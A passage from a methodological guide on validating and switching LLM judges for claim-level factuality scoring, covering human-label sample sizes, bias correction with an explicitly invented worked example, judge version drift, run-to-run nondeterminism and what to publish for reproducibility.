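Labeling a few claims from each of many answers is therefore better than labeling every claim from a few answers. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) checked a judge on 480 items, with 48 for each medical question. Even if the correlation between items on the same question (ρ) were only 0.05, those 480 items would provide only as much information as about 143 independent ones.

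Sixty answers with five claims each is a reasonable minimum, since *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual threshold for this kind of correction. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that with fewer groups, standard margins can be wrong even after adjusting for related items. Another way to estimate the margin is to repeatedly draw random samples of whole answers, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does.

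A small pilot can help set the sample size, but *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) warns that a pilot that overstates agreement leads to too few human labels. Rerunning the judge can't make up for the missing labels. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same judge carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

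At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid for three annotators, 300 claims would cost $2,250.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team scores models A and B on 500 prompts, with about 20 claims per answer, or about 10,000 per model. The open judge accepts 62 percent of A's claims and 55 percent of B's. People then label 300 of these claims, five from each of 30 answers per model.

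| Human label | Claims | Closed judge accepts | Open judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 165 | 152 (0.92) | 148 (0.90) |
| Unsupported | 135 | 20 (0.15) | 27 (0.20) |

The closed judge agrees with people on 267 claims (89 percent) and the open judge on 256 (85 percent). The open judge's acceptance rates correct its scores as follows:

Model A: (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.60

Model B: (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.50

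A's lead grows from 7 points to 10. The next table adds 95 percent margins, again with a ρ of 0.1. Its figures rest on the assumption that the judge's acceptance rates are the same for both models, although the team can't be sure of that.

| Method | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62 ± 1.6 | 55 ± 1.7 | 7 ± 2.3 |
| Corrected, same rates for both models | 60 ± 6.9 | 50 ± 7.3 | 10 ± 3.6 |
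| Corrected, separate rates | 60 ± 9.6 | 50 ± 9.9 | 10 ± 13.7 |
| PPI++ | 60 ± 6.7 | 50 ± 6.8 | 10 ± 9.5 |
| Human labels only | 60 ± 9.3 | 50 ± 9.5 | 10 ± 13.3 |

The uncorrected scores have the narrowest margins, but those margins leave out the judge's errors.

Using the same rates for both models gives A a clear lead, but that result holds only if the judge's rates are the same for both models' claims. Without that assumption, each model's rates are estimated from only 150 labels, and the margin of error is slightly wider than with the human labels alone. PPI++, which adjusts each model's human score using the judge's verdicts, narrows the margin enough to put A just ahead. Fiedler found PPI++ the most consistently reliable of the methods tested when the judge was reasonably good.

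### Accept, refuse or label more

A simple rule is to accept the open judge for a given use if the whole 95 percent interval is within the limit from step 1, and to reject it if the whole interval is outside. If the limit falls inside the interval, the team needs more labels and should keep the closed judge in the meantime. For an absolute level, the margin has to be smaller than the limit.

In the example, the decision depends on the use:

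- **Ranking A and B.** The limit is that A's lead must be above zero. The PPI++ interval runs from 0.5 to 19.5 points, so the team can accept the open judge for this comparison. A true lead of three points would require far more labels.
- **Reporting a level to within five points.** The margins of 6.9 and 7.3 points are too wide. The closed judge's would be 5.7 and 6.0, so it fails as well. About 740 labels would bring the open judge within the limit.
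- **Finding errors.** The open judge may catch at most five percentage points fewer unsupported claims than the closed one. It rejected 108 of the 135, and the closed judge rejected 115, a difference of 5.2 points. Suppose the closed judge alone caught 16 of these claims and the open judge alone caught 9. The margin is then about eight points, so the result is undecided.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises against using a judge at all if the square of its correlation with human labels is below 0.2. For the open judge in the example, this figure is about 0.5, so each human label combined with the judge's verdicts is worth about two human labels used alone.

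Other published rules compare the new judge with human annotators rather than with the old judge. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) requires a judge's average kappa with human annotators to be within one standard deviation of the annotators' own average, which was 0.801. By default, *AltRA-Test* allows disagreement to rise by at most 10 percent when the judge replaces one of three annotators. It needs at least three human labels per item, but about 100 items are often enough. The paper advises against using the test when human agreement beyond chance is below 0.2, because random labels can pass when agreement is very low.

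To find individual errors, a team can also have people review only the doubtful verdicts. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) estimates the risk of each verdict from several judges' probabilities, without human labels. On a hallucination test, the majority vote of six judges was wrong 19.4 percent of the time overall, but only 7.9 percent on the half of verdicts with the lowest estimated risk. A simpler measure of uncertainty did almost as well, at 8.1 percent.

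### Rerun the pipeline with the open extractor

A verifier that works on the closed extractor's claims may do worse on the open extractor's, and the new claims can themselves lower the score, as they probably did in OpenFActScore. Running both extractors with both judges on the same answers separates the two effects. These scores for model A are again invented:

| Extractor | Closed judge | Open judge |
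|---|---|---|
| Closed | 61 | 62 |
| Open | 55 | 56 |

Here, changing the judge raises the score by one point, while changing the extractor lowers it by six. The drop could come from splitting answers into smaller claims, copying examples or missing claims, so the team should compare the number of claims per answer and read the claims that only one extractor produced.

The earlier human labels don't cover the new claims, so the team can label a second sample, marking malformed claims separately, to check whether the judge's acceptance rates still hold. After the switch, the team should rescore its old answers with the new pipeline instead of comparing new scores with those from the old pipeline.

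### When the judge's version changes

A closed judge can become unavailable in the middle of a project. Ayyagari planned to test an older version of Gemini Pro, but the cloud platform withdrew it during the study. A team that uses downloaded weights can choose when to upgrade.

Upgrading has its own risks. Zhang and Yang's main experiment, published in October 2026, compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges, using an exact identifier for each set of weights. The judges scored research proposals based on machine learning conference submissions. Zhang and Yang wanted to test the common assumption that newer judges are stricter, and found three different patterns:

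- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation.
- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so the average hardly changed but the order did.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and rewording the prompt restored part of the spread.

The suggested check makes about 200 judge calls before a new version goes into use. It covers 48 proposals, including some known to be sound and some known to be flawed.

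| Result of the check | Action |
|---|---|
| More than half of the scores are identical, or the judge barely separates sound proposals from flawed ones | Withhold the new judge |
| The order changes more than it does between two runs of the same version | Rescore everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Only the level changes, and more than 10 percent of decisions at the cut-off differ | Calibrate the new scores |

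Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, then applied them unchanged to two pairs of models reached through an API. By these thresholds, both pairs needed calibration. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the small check showed a shift of 0.45 standard deviations toward strictness. A larger test showed a shift of 0.73, so the small check had identified the right problem but understated its size. In the larger test, calibration reduced disagreement at the cut-off from 33 to 19 percent.

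The same choices apply to a claim verifier. If its acceptance rates change equally for all subject models, the correction formula can calibrate the scores. If they change more for some models than for others, the team should rescore the old answers. If the verifier now accepts almost every claim, supported or not, the team should not use it.

The study didn't test factual claims, and its main experiment compared only versions from the same model family. In a less formal check, switching between families was at least as disruptive as switching versions within one. Replacing a closed judge with an open one usually means switching families, so the check can't replace human labels.

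Fiedler points out that a team can test a new judge on its existing labeled claims without paying for new labels. The team should still add some claims from each new subject model to the labeled set.

### When the same version gives different verdicts

A closed model can give different verdicts on the same input even when you request a fixed version. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, published in September 2026, Ayyagari used four closed judges on Google's cloud platform to compare answers from ten models with a reference answer. Ayyagari ran the judges ten times on identical inputs with the temperature set to zero, which is meant to make a model always choose the most likely next word.

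| Judge | Verdicts that differed between two runs, Arena-Hard (percent) | Verdicts that differed between two runs, AlpacaEval 2 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57 | Not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94 | 5.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16 | 9.71 |

Most verdicts were the same in every run. Gemini's verdicts varied on 12.5 percent of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and where they varied, two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time. The differences largely canceled out in the averages, and Gemini put the same three models at the top in every run. But Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of the pairs of runs.

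If 5 percent of a claim verifier's verdicts changed between runs, its average score over 10,000 claims would barely move, but about one verdict would change in an answer with 25 claims. A team that reports errors in single answers should therefore run the verifier several times and flag claims whose label changes. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for any published ranking.

Ayyagari didn't test open-weight judges, factual claims or agreement with people. Ayyagari also left the platform's caching on, which may have hidden some of the variation.

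A judge with fixed weights can still give different verdicts when run again, as Pavlíček and colleagues found with a local model. Zhang and Yang ran each open judge twice at a temperature of 0.6, which allows some randomness in word choice. The rankings from the two runs had a Kendall's tau of 0.68 to 0.82 for most versions, but only 0.34 for Mistral Small 3.1. Setting the temperature to zero and fixing the random seed reduces the variation.

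### What to publish

Zhang and Yang released all 14,882 judge calls with model identifiers, random seeds and raw outputs, along with code that regenerates their tables. For a factuality scorer, others need these items to repeat the result:

- the exact revision of the extractor's and verifier's weights, their numerical precision, and the version of the software that ran them
- the complete prompts, including examples and system prompts, and the code that reads the verdicts
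- the decoding settings: temperature, random seed, output limit, and whether reasoning was on
- the subject models' answers and the full list of claims from each one
- the passages the verifier received for each claim, or their addresses and retrieval dates if copyright prevents publication
- the raw reply and final label for every claim, including replies the program couldn't read
- the human-labeled sample, the instructions to annotators, how the team chose the claims, and both judges' verdicts on them
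- both acceptance rates for each subject model, with their margins, and the uncorrected scores next to the corrected ones

Another team can use the labeled sample and its evidence to test its own judge against the human labels. The team should keep the sample's claims out of any training or prompt tuning.
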